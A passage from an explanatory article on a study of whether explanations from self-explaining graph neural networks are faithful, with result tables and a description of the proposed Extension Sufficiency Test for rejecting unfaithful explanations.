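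To find out, Azzolin and colleagues trained several architectures in the ordinary way, though with settings that favoured small explanations. Besides the coloured graphs and a set of molecules, they used handwritten digits cut into patches and sentences from film reviews, both converted to graphs. These are some of the outcomes:

| Data | Network | Accuracy | What the explanations mark |
|---|---|---|---|
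| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | Punctuation and stop words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | The entire sentence |

Meaningless explanations can therefore arise without anyone intending them, and a model's accuracy does not reveal them. The experiments made them somewhat more likely, because the researchers had added a comma and a full stop to every sentence and let DIR keep only 10 per cent of a sentence graph instead of the original 60. But the digits had no such additions, and the same architecture that found the emotional words in sentences still marked the background.

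### Catching explanations known to be false

People can also produce such explanations on purpose, including ones that look entirely plausible. For researchers this has a use, because explanations known to be false can test the faithfulness scores themselves. Azzolin and colleagues imagined an auditor who tries up to 50 alterations on each explanation. For a sufficiency score, the auditor rejects the explanation if any alteration outside it changes the predicted class. For a necessity score, the auditor rejects it if the class survives an alteration of the explanation itself. Every explanation in this test deserved rejection. The table shows the percentages rejected, as ranges over three architectures:

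| Data | Fid₋ | Fid₊ | Robust fidelity, sufficiency | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

The example with coloured nodes shows how the usual scores fail. Fid₋ keeps only the green node, so the red and blue counts tie at zero. The extractor then returns green again and the prediction stays the same, which makes the explanation look perfectly sufficient. Robust fidelity deletes only edges, which leaves the red and blue counts unchanged. Fid₊ removes the green node, which the classifier depends on, so the prediction may well change and the node appears necessary.

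The last column belongs to the score that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test or EST. It considers every graph $G'$ that contains the explanation $R$ and lies within the original graph, and records the largest change in the prediction:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \,\subseteq\, G' \,\subseteq\, G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two predictions. For the graph with five red and three blue nodes, one such $G'$ consists of the green node, the violet node and the three blue nodes. It has more blue nodes than red, so the extractor returns the violet node. The prediction flips even though $G'$ still contains the green node, so the explanation fails.

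A real graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so EST samples them, which probably explains some of the misses. If a graph has 20 red nodes and 2 blue ones, only 23 of the roughly 4.2 million ways to keep or drop these nodes leave more blue than red, so 50 random samples will almost never include one. With more samples, the rejection rate rose to about 65 per cent in the paper's experiment.

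EST takes the worst case, but it still accepted many explanations of the ordinarily trained networks. It rejected 99.5 per cent of the explanations that marked the background of digits and only 2.4 per cent of those that marked the digit. For sentences, it rejected 49.5 per cent of the explanations made of punctuation and stop words, and 4.3 per cent of those made of emotional words.

The test can still reject a faithful explanation, because some sampled subgraphs are unlike anything in the training data and may change the prediction for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider rejecting a faithful explanation less harmful than leading a user to trust an unfaithful one. Someone who wants to compare good explainers, not just reject bad explanations, may disagree.

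EST also cannot detect irrelevant parts of an explanation. GSAT's explanations for the sentences had a rejection rate of zero because they contained the entire sentence, so there was nothing outside them to alter. A necessity score that uses a fixed number of deletions would penalise these explanations for their size. But necessity scores are poor at rejecting the green node as an explanation, because removing it leaves the classifier with no input it can use.
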